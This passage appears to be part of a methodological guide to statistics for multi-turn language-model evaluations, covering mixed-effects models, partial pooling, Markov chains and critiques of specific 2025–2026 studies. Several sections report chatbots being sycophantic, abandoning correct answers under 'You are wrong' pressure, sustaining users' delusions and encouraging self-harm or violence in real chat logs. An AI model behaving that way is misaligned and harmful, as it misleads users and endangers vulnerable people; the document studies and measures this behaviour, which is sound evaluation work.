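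With a single coefficient β₂, B's odds of failure differ from A's by the same factor in all circumstances. If the factor varies, the formula needs an interaction. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated distressed users with and without delusional beliefs, and modelled whether a chatbot intervened by directing them towards help. Delusion multiplied the odds of intervention by 1.62 when distress was mild. When the user mentioned harm, an interaction of 0.39 reduced this ratio to 1.62 × 0.39 = 0.63. The formula gave each chatbot its own baseline but used the same effect of delusion for all of them. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when users were delusional, and three smaller open-weight models less often, so the ratio of 0.63 averages over effects in opposite directions.

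The scenario effect s treats the scenarios as a sample from a wider population. A model without it treats five runs of one scenario as if they were runs of five different scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of an average pass rate and show that repeated runs reduce only the part of that variance that comes from variation within a task. In the earlier example of 40 scenarios with five runs each, the standard error is 1.86 percentage points, and more runs of the same scenarios could never bring it below 1.5.

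The scenario effect also makes comparisons between language models more precise, because it removes difficulty that they share. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how much precision is lost without a term of this kind. Six small open-weight models answered the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random intercept for subject alone, a linear mixed model gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding an intercept for each question within its subject lowered this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. Differences between subjects already cancelled in the comparison because every model answered questions from every subject, but the difficulty of individual questions stayed in the residual until it had its own term. Without that term, reaching the same standard error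 would take about 46% more questions.

Mandujano Reyes recommends both terms for multi-turn conversations too. If the user's messages are scripted, every model gets the same question at turn 3, and the advice applies directly. A simulated user who adapts to the replies sends each model a different message at turn 3, so the models mainly have the scenario in common.

Which scenarios are hard can also vary by model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models and gives each combination of model and benchmark its own random effect, because these effects can change a ranking even when the models' average effects stay the same. For two models and many scenarios, the corresponding term is `(1 + model | scenario)`.

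The conversation effect c raises or lowers the risk at every turn of a conversation. Omitting it makes the standard error for a difference between models too small, by a factor of the square root of the design effect in the simplest case. Judd and colleagues included random intercepts for clinicians and scripted statements, but not for conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) included conversation and annotator intercepts in its main comparison, but then compared results by turn length with chi-square tests, which treat every classification as independent.

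Finally, the random slope d lets the risk rise in some conversations and fall in others. Omitting it makes the standard error of the average slope too small. Suppose that in a linear version of the running example, the conversations' slopes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points per turn. A model without random slopes would give a standard error of 0.20 points for the average slope, when the correct value is 0.24. With 20 turns per conversation and a standard deviation of 1 point, the figures would be 0.07 and 0.10. The same problem arises for any effect that varies between clusters. For example, the formula in Aquilina and colleagues lets 30 simulated personas differ in their baseline but not in how strongly delusion affects the chatbot's reply.

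### Partial pooling

Suppose one conversation in the running example fails at 6 of its 10 turns, against an average of 10%. An analyst could take the 60% at face value, or ignore it and use 10% for every conversation. A mixed model does something in between, called partial pooling. When the risks follow a beta distribution, the estimate for a conversation of m turns is

average + w × (own rate − average), where w = m × ICC/(1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

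With an ICC of 0.3 and 10 turns, w is 3/3.7 = 0.81, and the estimate is 10% + 0.81 × 50% = 51%. With only three turns, w would be 0.56, which would pull a rate of 60% to 38%. Three turns can't produce exactly 60%, but the same formula gives:

| Failures | Own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 42% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 51% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 58% |

Shrinking the estimates toward the overall mean is justified because an extreme rate from a few turns is probably extreme partly by chance. A logistic mixed model with normally distributed effects gives almost the same estimates here, 51% for 6 failures in 10 turns and 42% for 2 failures in 3 turns.

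Partial pooling is useful for deciding which scenarios or conversations to inspect, because it stops the shortest ones from filling both ends of the ranking. It assumes that the overall average is a sensible guess for the conversation in question. If the conversation belongs to a category known to be risky, the category should enter as a fixed effect, so that the estimate moves towards that category's average. The pooled estimates vary less than the true risks do, so evaluators should measure heterogeneity with the random-effect variance rather than the spread of these estimates.

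In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend logistic mixed models for benchmarks partly because of these extra estimates. According to NIST's summary of the work, which covers 22 language models, estimates of each question's difficulty help find faulty questions. The variance estimates also distinguish tasks with similar average scores. The tested models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. Similarly, a 10% failure rate per turn could come from a few very risky conversations or from a moderate risk in all of them, and these need different fixes.

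### Effects in one conversation and effects on average

The coefficients of a logistic mixed model are conditional effects, which describe a change within a conversation whose random effects stay fixed. They are larger than the effects on the average failure rate across conversations.

Suppose the conversation effects have a standard deviation of 2 and the log-odds in a typical conversation are −3.42. This gives an average failure rate of 10% and an ICC of 0.29, almost the same as in the running example. Now add 1.0 to the log-odds of every conversation:

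| | Typical conversation | Average over conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| After | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Change in log-odds | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The population-average effect is smaller because it averages over conversations with very different risks. A given change in log-odds barely changes the risk, in percentage points, of a conversation already near 0% or 100%. A common approximation divides the conditional coefficient by √(1 + 0.346 × SD²). With a standard deviation of 2, a conditional coefficient of 1.0 becomes about 0.65, though the exact figure depends on the baseline risk. Neither number is a biased version of the other. But two studies can find the same average effect and report different conditional coefficients because one used more varied scenarios.

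Someone deciding which model to deploy usually needs the population-average effect, because it describes how many failures users will see. The conditional effect answers questions about one conversation, such as whether another round of pressure makes the model more likely to give in. A mixed model estimates the conditional effect directly, and the analyst can get the population-average effect by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the distribution of the random effects. Setting the random effects to zero instead is an easy mistake, which in this example would give 3.2% and understate the average failure rate by two-thirds.

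Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the population-average effect directly. The analyst writes a formula with turn and model but no random effects, and guesses how turns within a conversation are correlated, for example that all pairs are equally correlated. GEE uses this guess to weight the data, then calculates cluster-robust standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong. Lin lists GEE alongside multilevel models and the bootstrap for analysing dependent observations. GEE needs many clusters, for the reasons given earlier, and doesn't estimate how risk varies between conversations. It also generally needs conversations to end for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. If each conversation stops at its first failure, later turns come only from those that haven't failed yet, and the turn coefficient describes this shrinking group.

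Linear models have the advantage that the conditional and average effects are the same. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses a linear model with a random intercept for each conversation to estimate how many new private items GPT-J-6B discloses at each turn. Each coefficient is therefore an effect on the mean number of items. The turn coefficient was between 0.008 and 0.016 items per turn in three repetitions of the experiment.

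The log-odds scale also causes confusion about the ICC. Software often reports the share of variance between clusters on that scale, where the residual variance is fixed at π²/3 = 3.29. For a between-cluster standard deviation of 2, the share is 4/(4 + 3.29) = 0.55, but the ICC of the 0/1 scores is 0.29. Using 0.55 in the design-effect formula for ten turns would give 5.9 instead of 3.6. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images and text, the item-level standard deviation is 1.66. This corresponds to 45% of the total variance on the log-odds scale, but the paper describes it as 45% of the residual variance. The ICC of the scores is lower than 45%.

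### Effects within and between conversations

A random intercept doesn't remove all confounding by conversation. The random-intercept model assumes that conversation effects are unrelated to the predictors, but they often are related. In a made-up example, there are two types of conversation. In the first, the user insists at 8 turns out of 10 and the evaluated model fails at 20% of turns. In the second, the user insists at 2 turns out of 10 and the evaluated model fails at 5% of turns. Within each type, the failure rate is the same whether or not the user insists. But with equal numbers of each type, the overall failure rate is 17% at turns where the user insists and 8% at other turns.

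An ordinary random-intercept model gives a mixture of the effect within conversations (zero) and the difference between them. Centring separates the two. The analyst calculates each conversation's average of the predictor, subtracts it from the value at each turn, and enters both:

```
fail ~ turn + insist_within + insist_between + (1 | conversation)
```

The coefficient of `insist_within` compares turns in the same conversation, and the coefficient of `insist_between` compares conversations whose users insist more often with those whose users insist less often. Schessl made the same separation more simply by subtracting conversation averages. Even the within-conversation coefficient isn't necessarily causal, because a user may insist in response to the model's earlier replies.

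Subtracting the overall mean from turn number, as *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* does, only changes which turn the intercept and the other coefficients describe. It doesn't separate effects within conversations from differences between them. Turn number mixes the two only when conversations differ in length. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) predicts a safety score for the whole conversation from its number of turns and finds a coefficient of 0.082 per turn, with a standard error of 0.003. This coefficient compares only longer conversations with shorter ones, so it doesn't show that replies get safer as a conversation goes on. The small standard error also depends on assuming the effect is the same in all 14 groups of data, since the model gave the groups random intercepts but not random slopes.

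### When the model fits badly

A random intercept makes every pair of turns in a conversation equally correlated on the log-odds scale. Under carry-over, this assumption fails and the standard error of a trend is too small, by about 38% in the earlier comparison of early and late turns. An analyst can add a conversation-level deviation that persists from turn to turn and gradually fades. brms and the R package glmmTMB support this, but lme4 doesn't. The analyst can instead include the previous outcome as a predictor, but this changes what the other coefficients mean.

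**Rare failures.** If a language model never fails in the data, the maximum likelihood estimate of its log-odds of failure is minus infinity, and the software typically prints a large negative number with a huge standard error. For example, Aquilina and colleagues found no harm enablement by GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 in the baseline condition. In Judd and colleagues' data, by contrast, nearly every reply expressed empathy, and they warn that the resulting fits were nearly singular. A plain count is more informative in such cases. If 200 independent conversations contain no failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the share of conversations with a failure is 1.5%.

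**Non-convergence and singular fits.** Ten 0/1 scores give little information about one conversation's slope, so models with random slopes often fail to converge. Rescaling turn number sometimes helps, as does dropping the correlation between intercepts and slopes (`||` instead of `|` in an lme4 formula). Dropping the random slopes altogether may avoid these problems, but the standard error will again be too small. Bootstrapping the average trend by conversation is then a useful check.

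In a singular fit, the software estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. Mandujano Reyes simulated weakly clustered data, and the software estimated both random-effect variances as zero, which reduced the mixed model to an ordinary regression that ignores clustering. A variance estimate of zero is therefore poor evidence that conversations don't differ.

### Bayesian priors and HiBayES

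A Bayesian model adds a prior, a distribution over the parameter values considered plausible before the analyst sees the data. Priors keep estimates finite when failures are rare and keep variance estimates from being exactly zero. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known framework of this kind for AI evaluations. It fits hierarchical models by simulation, usually with four separate chains of random draws. The user then checks that the chains agree, that very few draws "diverged" (a numerical failure) and that the effective number of independent draws is large enough. If sampling goes badly, the framework can draw a standard normal value and multiply it by the random-effect standard deviation instead of drawing the effect directly. This is mathematically equivalent but often easier to sample when the standard deviation may be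 close to zero.

In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy as 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and its overall accuracy as about midway between the two. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, which Luettgau and colleagues regard as an overestimate. It is better described as an estimate of a different quantity, because it weights all questions equally, whereas the hierarchical model weights the two domains equally.

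The same example shows why an evaluator shouldn't copy priors from one setting to another. The prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but one domain is 0.9 above their midpoint and the other is 0.9 below. With thousands of questions, the prior has little effect on the estimates. With 20 questions per domain, it would pull the two estimates most of the way together. The prior for the overall mean has a standard deviation of 1, so 95% of its weight is on rates between 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for benchmark accuracy, but a failure rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, far outside that range. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors alone before fitting the model, which would reveal this kind of mismatch.

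Their rule for treating two language models as equivalent is harder to defend. It counts them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that gets 10 out of 20 questions right has an interval from roughly 30% to 70%, so it would count as equivalent to any model whose interval falls within that range. A better test is whether the difference between the models falls, with high probability, within a margin the evaluator chose in advance.

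*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This is useful when each run is expensive. However, priors and partial pooling make estimates more stable even when they don't make them more accurate.

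The largest published application is probably the cybersecurity part of a test by government AI institutes, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Two anonymous open-weight models, E and F, attempted 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, normally ten times each, while the testers varied temperature (the randomness of the output), tools, prompts and token limits. The analysis had no term for turns because the outcome was success at a whole task.

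The best of several candidate models nested tasks within benchmarks and used a beta-binomial distribution for the number of successes. A binomial distribution assumes that all attempts counted together have the same chance of success, whereas a beta-binomial lets that chance vary, as the beta distribution did for conversations above. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found that the beta-binomial fitted repeated runs of two other benchmarks markedly better than the binomial. The testers gave main effects a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of its weight on odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1. For interactions they used a standard deviation of 0.5, which narrows that range to between 0.38 and 2.7 and made the model converge better.

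The choice of benchmark mattered most, and higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The analysis found no significant effect of removing individual tools, although raw success rates fell when the testers removed them, most sharply for Model E without its command-line tools. Both results can be right, because the statistical model allowed the effect of temperature to differ between E and F, but not the effect of tools, and so averaged a larger drop with a smaller one. A credible interval that includes zero also does not rule out a real effect.

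## How are transitions between speech acts estimated and tested?

Transition probabilities describe which speech acts tend to follow which, for example whether a hedged reply leads back to a full answer or on to a refusal. The mixed-effects models above don't describe this. To estimate transition probabilities, an analyst first codes each utterance by its speech act, which is what the utterance does (asking, refusing, hedging, conceding). The transition probability from X to Y is the probability that the next utterance is of kind Y, given that the present one is of kind X.

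### Coding the utterances

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in lectures in 1955 that people use utterances to perform actions such as promising or warning. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists including Gene Sackett, Roger Bakeman and John Gottman developed sequential analysis to study interactions within couples and between parents and infants. They coded each behaviour in order and tested whether, for example, one spouse's complaint followed the other's more often than expected by chance.

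Computational linguists then automated the coding. In *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Stolcke and colleagues (2000) used 1,155 telephone conversations with 42 kinds of dialogue act. Their program inferred each act from the words, the intonation and the preceding acts. From transcripts, it labelled 71% of acts correctly, compared with 84% for people and 35% by chance. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) trains a model to predict the next act in a counselling session and penalises predictions that depart from the transition probabilities in real sessions.

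The choice of categories determines which transitions an analyst can see. *Latent-IM* (2026) maps the labels of three dialogue collections onto five moves: acknowledge, check, explain, query and reply. The "reply" category includes both yes and no answers, which is fine for studying turn-taking but not for studying whether a model gives in. *Latent-IM* also keeps some utterances in the context but excludes them as prediction targets. An analyst who deleted them before counting transitions would wrongly treat their neighbours as adjacent.

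Coders also need to be able to agree on the categories. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a separate study from *DelusionEval*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) reduced 53 codes to 28 over several rounds of discussion. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.61 between human coders and 0.57 between the language model judge and the human majority. For single codes, with 20 test messages each, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.90 (the chatbot expresses romantic interest) to about zero (it expresses friendship). A message can have several of these codes at once, so each code forms its own yes-or-no sequence instead of being one state in a single sequence.

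### Estimating a Markov chain from counts

A first-order Markov chain is a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Earlier states add nothing once the present one is known. Suppose a judge labels every reply in 200 made-up conversations of ten turns as an answer, a hedge or a refusal. Each conversation has nine transitions, so there are 1,800 in total:

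| Present reply | Next: answer | Next: hedge | Next: refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Hedge | 160 | 160 | 80 | 400 |
| Refuse | 40 | 80 | 280 | 400 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the maximum likelihood estimates of the transition probabilities:

| Present reply | Answer | Hedge | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hedge | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
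| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

To forecast two turns ahead, the analyst adds up the possible routes. After a refusal, the probability of a refusal two turns later is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.535. Further ahead, the starting point matters less and less, and the probabilities approach fixed long-run shares. These are the shares that one more step leaves unchanged. For answers, this means

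share of answers = 0.80 × answers + 0.40 × hedges + 0.10 × refusals

Solving this with the matching equation for hedges and the condition that the shares sum to 1 gives about 55% answers, 22% hedges and 24% refusals (the rounded figures add to 101%). The chain also implies an average run of 1/(1 − 0.70) ≈ 3.3 refusals.

If the Markov chain model is correct and its transition probabilities are the same for every conversation, the transitions out of a state behave like independent draws. The standard error of the 0.70 is then √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points, with no adjustment for a design effect. If the transition probabilities differ between conversations, this standard error is usually too small, and bootstrapping whole conversations gives a more reliable one.

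The example omits the user's messages, which come between the replies. An analyst can include them by estimating one matrix for how the model responds to each user act and another for how the user responds to each reply. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) reports separate matrices for each speaker in each pairing of models, such as GPT-6 Luna against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Separating the matrices by pairing is sensible because a model's transitions may depend on its partner.

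Some simplified transition models rule out effects that an evaluator wants to find. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) generates outlines for health dialogues from a chain in which each user act depends on the previous user act and each system act depends on the current user act, so system acts never affect later acts. This is acceptable for writing varied outlines, but fitting the same chain to a safety evaluation would assume that the model's own replies don't affect later turns.

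### Testing whether the present reply matters

The simplest alternative to a chain is independence, in which all three rows of the matrix are the same. To test it, the analyst multiplies each count in the table by the logarithm of its transition probability divided by the overall share of that next act, adds up the results and doubles the sum. This statistic is about 870 here, whereas it would exceed 9.5 in only 5% of data sets if replies were independent.

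When there are only two states, Simhi and colleagues use a simpler measure. They add the two probabilities of staying in the same state and treat a total above 1 as a sign of carry-over. For the harmful requests described earlier, the total is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Subtracting 1 gives the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal and after a non-refusal, which is also the lag-1 autocorrelation once the chain has reached its stationary distribution. A total above 1 shows that neighbouring scores are related, but both carry-over and heterogeneity can produce such a total.

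A high repetition rate alone isn't evidence of dependence either. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compares 322 emotional-support chats between people and GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Llama-2-70B-Chat with 50 conversations between people. The models repeated their supportive tactics from one turn to the next at a rate of 0.50–0.56, nearly double the human rate. But they also used fewer tactics, which makes repetition by chance more likely. In the three-state example, 69% of replies are of the same kind as the previous reply, compared with the 40% expected if replies were independent and each kind were equally as common as before. Only the difference of 29 percentage points reflects the order of the replies.

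### Testing whether earlier replies matter too

The Markov assumption requires a different test, which compares the first-order chain with a second-order chain, whose probabilities depend on the last two states. Suppose 360 of the refusals have a reply before and after them. Of these, 245 followed another refusal, and 196 of those (80%) were followed by another. The other 115 followed an answer or a hedge, and only 56 (49%) were followed by a refusal. Under a first-order chain, both groups should have a rate near 70%. The difference between the groups is about six standard errors, so the first-order chain is wrong.

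The full test uses the same kind of statistic as before but needs much more data. With three acts, a second-order chain has 18 free probabilities, compared with 6 for a first-order chain. With ten acts it has 900, and many two-act histories would rarely occur, which makes the usual significance thresholds unreliable. A better option is to simulate many data sets from the fitted first-order chain, with the same number and length of conversations, and see how often the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. The analyst can also check which chain better predicts conversations not used in the fitting.

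A first-order chain can fail for several reasons. The model may respond to older turns, which remain in its context. Conversations may differ from one another throughout. The categories may also be too coarse. Suppose the three-state chain above is exactly right, but the judge records only "answer" and "no answer". After a single non-answer that follows an answer, the probability of an answer is 32.5%. After two or more non-answers in a row, it averages 22%, because more of the later non-answers are refusals. The two-state version would therefore fail the test even though a first-order chain generated the data.

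To test whether transition probabilities change with turn number, the analyst can estimate one matrix for the early transitions and another for the late ones, and compare them. With three acts, the second matrix adds six free probabilities. If conversations can end early, "ended" should be its own state, because otherwise the later matrix describes only the conversations that lasted.

**Covariates.** With two outcomes, a chain is a logistic regression that includes the previous outcome as a predictor. To find out whether insistence by the user affects failures, an analyst could fit

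log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × failed before + β₂ × insists + β₃ × failed before × insists

With made-up coefficients of −3, 2.5, 0.7 and −0.7, the probabilities of failure are:

| | User doesn't insist | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| After an acceptable reply | 5% | 9% |
| After a failure | 38% | 38% |

Insisting nearly doubles the chance that the model starts to fail but has no effect on whether it recovers. When there are three or more acts, multinomial regression can estimate the same kinds of effects.

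**Hidden Markov models.** In a hidden Markov model, the chain runs over unobserved states, and each state produces speech acts with its own probabilities. In Stolcke and colleagues' program, the dialogue acts were the hidden states and the words were the observations. In an evaluation, the hidden states could be modes of behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time in a guarded mode and 5% in an open mode, stays in its mode with probability 95% at each turn, and spends half its time in each. The probability that its next reply is a refusal is 52% after a refusal followed by an answer, and 12% after two answers. The two differ because a single answer is only weak evidence that the model has left the guarded mode. A first-order chain over the observed acts would give the same probability in both cases.

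Analysts usually fit these models with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden states and the probabilities. They choose the number of states by how well the model predicts new conversations. The fitted states are statistical summaries, so finding a "guarded" state doesn't show that the language model has such a mode internally. A state that almost never changes within a conversation may just reflect a lasting difference between conversations.

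### Why an average curve doesn't test the Markov assumption

The clearest use of a two-state chain on language models is in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* by He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated one of three follow-ups ("Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong") for nine turns, without adding new information. Most of this work used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, both now superseded, and the main results are for 2,985 maths problems.

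The two states are right and wrong. From 80% of the data, He and colleagues estimated the probability of switching from right to wrong (p_TF) and from wrong to right (p_FT). They then took the first-turn accuracy in the other 20% and applied the two probabilities repeatedly to simulate later turns. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so accuracy × p_TF = (1 − accuracy) × p_FT. Solving for accuracy gives their formula:

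stationary accuracy = p_FT/(p_TF + p_FT)

| Model and follow-up | First turn | Lowest in ten turns | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the three follow-ups, stationary accuracy was 6.6 points below first-turn accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and 12.0 points below for Gemini. When the follow-ups also reworded the question, Gemini's average drop was 4.0 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 13 to 35 points with reworded maths problems, and GPT-4o lost 2 to 6 on general-knowledge questions. In a control run, He and colleagues repeated 500 questions to Gemini without a follow-up phrase, and accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points. The follow-ups therefore probably caused most of the decline.

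Accuracy can also rise. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, started at about 10% and rose by roughly 2 percentage points. A model that guesses again after a wrong guess will sometimes pick the right option, so a rise from a very low starting point doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

He and colleagues conclude that the chain captures the dynamics because simulated accuracy stayed close to observed accuracy. At turn 10 of "Think again", the gap was 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini. But this check has little to do with the Markov assumption. In any set of answers, whatever produced them,

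next accuracy = accuracy × share of right answers kept + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers corrected

If the two shares stay roughly constant from turn to turn, applying their averages will reproduce the accuracy curve, even if the answers depend heavily on earlier turns. The close match is therefore evidence that the switching rates were fairly stable. In the refusal example, the average rate of 70% gives the right share of refusals at the next turn whether or not it combines rates of 80% and 49%. But with those two rates, about 8% of runs of refusals in long conversations would last ten turns or more, compared with 4% in a first-order chain with a rate of 70%.

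Log loss figures from He and colleagues suggest that a good fit to average accuracy can reveal little about individual answers. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the chain gave to what happened. For GPT-4.1-nano under "Think again", it was 0.57. The model's accuracy in that experiment was between 25% and 30%, and predicting a probability in that range for every answer would give a log loss between 0.56 and 0.61. The chain was therefore hardly more useful than the average for predicting individual answers, although its accuracy curve was almost perfect.

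Better checks use features that the average curve doesn't determine. The analyst can simulate whole conversations and compare them with the observed ones on the number of switches per conversation, the lengths of runs, and the share of conversations that are correct at every turn.

Estimates of stationary accuracy also depend on extrapolation. For Gemini with the "Are you sure?" follow-up, the estimate is 10.6 points below the lowest accuracy observed in ten turns. If accuracy was still near that low at turn 10, the implied switching rates are about 3% per turn from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, and the remaining gap between observed and stationary accuracy would take about 16 more turns to halve. Raising the wrong-to-right rate by half a percentage point would increase stationary accuracy from 26% to about 34%. He and colleagues computed no error bars, and nobody has checked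 whether the rates stay constant that long.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) makes a similar inference about models that start in disagreement and may come to agree. It pools the switching rates of all conversations and finds that the resulting curve closely follows the observed share in agreement. It takes this as a sign that a first-order chain is sufficient. The claim is reasonable because it covers only agreement "when aggregated", but the same evidence wouldn't support forecasts for a single conversation.

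### What follows what in 19 people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues studied transitions in chat logs they collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the chatbot was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. For each pair of codes, X and Y, they took every message with code X and checked whether Y appeared at least once in the next three messages, rather than fitting a Markov chain.

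Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express it within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The figure caption describes these numbers as odds ratios. The romantic-interest code applied to 45,086 messages, or 11.5% of the total, so their baseline for a three-message window is 1 − (1 − 0.115)³ = 31%. The 7.4 can't be a ratio of probabilities, because 7.4 times 31% is more than 100%. As an odds ratio, it corresponds to a rise from 31% to about 77%, or roughly 2.5 times the baseline probability.

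The intervals, described in the appendix, come from counting each occurrence of X as one trial, which succeeds if Y appears in the window. A weak prior worth two extra trials pulls the estimates for rare pairs towards the baseline, and the result is a beta distribution for the probability of success. This method treats all occurrences as independent, which creates two problems.

The smaller problem is that windows overlap. If user and chatbot alternate, the three messages after a user's message include two chatbot replies, and the second is also the first reply in the window of the user's next message. If every user message has code X and each reply has a 50% chance of code Y, the overlap alone creates a correlation of 1/3 between neighbouring trials and makes the true standard error about 1.3 times the reported one.

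The larger problem is that the messages come from only 19 people, one of whom supplied 31% of them and two of whom supplied 48%. When users are weighted by message count, the 19 provide as much information about users in general as 6.5 equally weighted users would. Treating the 24,678 user messages that express romantic interest as independent gives a 95% interval of about half a percentage point either side of 77%. If the true probability varied between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval for users in general would extend about 15 points either side.

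The problem is worse for the rarest and most serious codes. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10% of them (seven messages). Only three users sent five or more such messages. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged violence after a third of them. Only two users sent five or more of these. (One passage gives 17% instead, but the introduction and a figure caption give a third.) These results show that such replies happened, but the messages are too few, and from too few people, to estimate how often chatbots respond this way.

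The baseline is also a poor comparison. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it wrongly assumes independence between messages, and argue that this should only make the reported differences smaller. They are probably right about independence, but the baseline also pools all users, which makes the differences larger. Suppose romantic exchanges occurred only in logs that make up 42% of the data, and the chatbot expressed romantic interest in 52% of its replies there, whatever the user had just written. The code would then apply to about 22% of chatbot messages overall, close to the real figure. After a user's romantic message, the probability of at least one romantic reply among the next two would be 1 − 0.48² = 77%. The odds ratio would be 7.4, even though the user's message had no effect on the replies.

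The real data are less extreme, since most of the users expressed romantic interest at some point, and it is very plausible that the chatbot plays along. But the 7.4 could come from a chatbot that responds to romantic messages or from one that is romantic with certain users whatever they write. It would be much more informative to compare the replies to romantic messages with the replies to the same user's other messages, and to resample users when computing the interval.

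### Which messages come before long conversations

Moore and colleagues also tested whether some codes predict how long a conversation continues. For each code, they regressed the logarithm of the number of remaining messages on whether a message had the code, controlling for how far through the conversation the message came. Romantic interest from either side was associated with more than twice as many remaining messages. They did cluster the standard errors by user in this analysis, but with 19 very unequal clusters, the standard errors are probably still too small without the corrections for few clusters.

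The control variable makes the estimate hard to interpret. The number of remaining messages is the conversation's total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so comparing messages at the same fraction amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The regression shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The result would be the same whether romance made people stay or tended to develop in chats that were long for other reasons. The abstract allows for both possibilities, but the conclusion that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations" goes beyond the evidence.

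### A model with fading influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost the same logs with a method that avoids several of these problems. It models the log-odds that each message endorses a delusion. Each earlier endorsement by the user or the chatbot adds to the log-odds, and its influence fades by a constant proportion per turn. Each user has their own baseline and strengths of influence, so the comparison no longer depends on a baseline pooled over users, and the method doesn't need a fixed window.

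The estimated strength of influence was 5.68 from user to chatbot and 1.25 from chatbot to user. The difference in effect is smaller than this, because the model lets an endorsement fade by one step before it has any effect. The effect on the next message is 1.25 from user to chatbot and 0.53 from chatbot to user, which multiply the odds by 3.5 and 1.7 respectively. The user's influence also faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns compared with 0.81 for the chatbot's.

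The strongest pathway overall was from the chatbot to itself. Its earlier endorsements raised its log-odds of endorsing again by 1.09 on average, and Mehta and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 0.77 to 1.40 by resampling users. The other three pathways averaged between 0.24 and 0.39. They conclude that users cause sharp, brief rises in delusional content and chatbots sustain it, but they state that temporal dependence doesn't prove causation.

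Differences between conversations are an alternative explanation that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The model has random effects for users but not for conversations. If someone discusses a theory of faster-than-light travel in one chat and recipes in another, the chatbot's endorsements will cluster in the first chat, and the model will attribute some of that clustering to the chatbot's influence on itself. The judge also saw the three preceding messages, which could add some persistence, as in Schessl's corpus.

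### Discourse moves that pass between models

When two language models talk to each other, an experimenter can change the partner, which was impossible with the chat logs. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with each model facing either a copy of itself or a different model. A judge scored every turn from 0 to 1 on eight traits, including agreement, rebuttal, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself).

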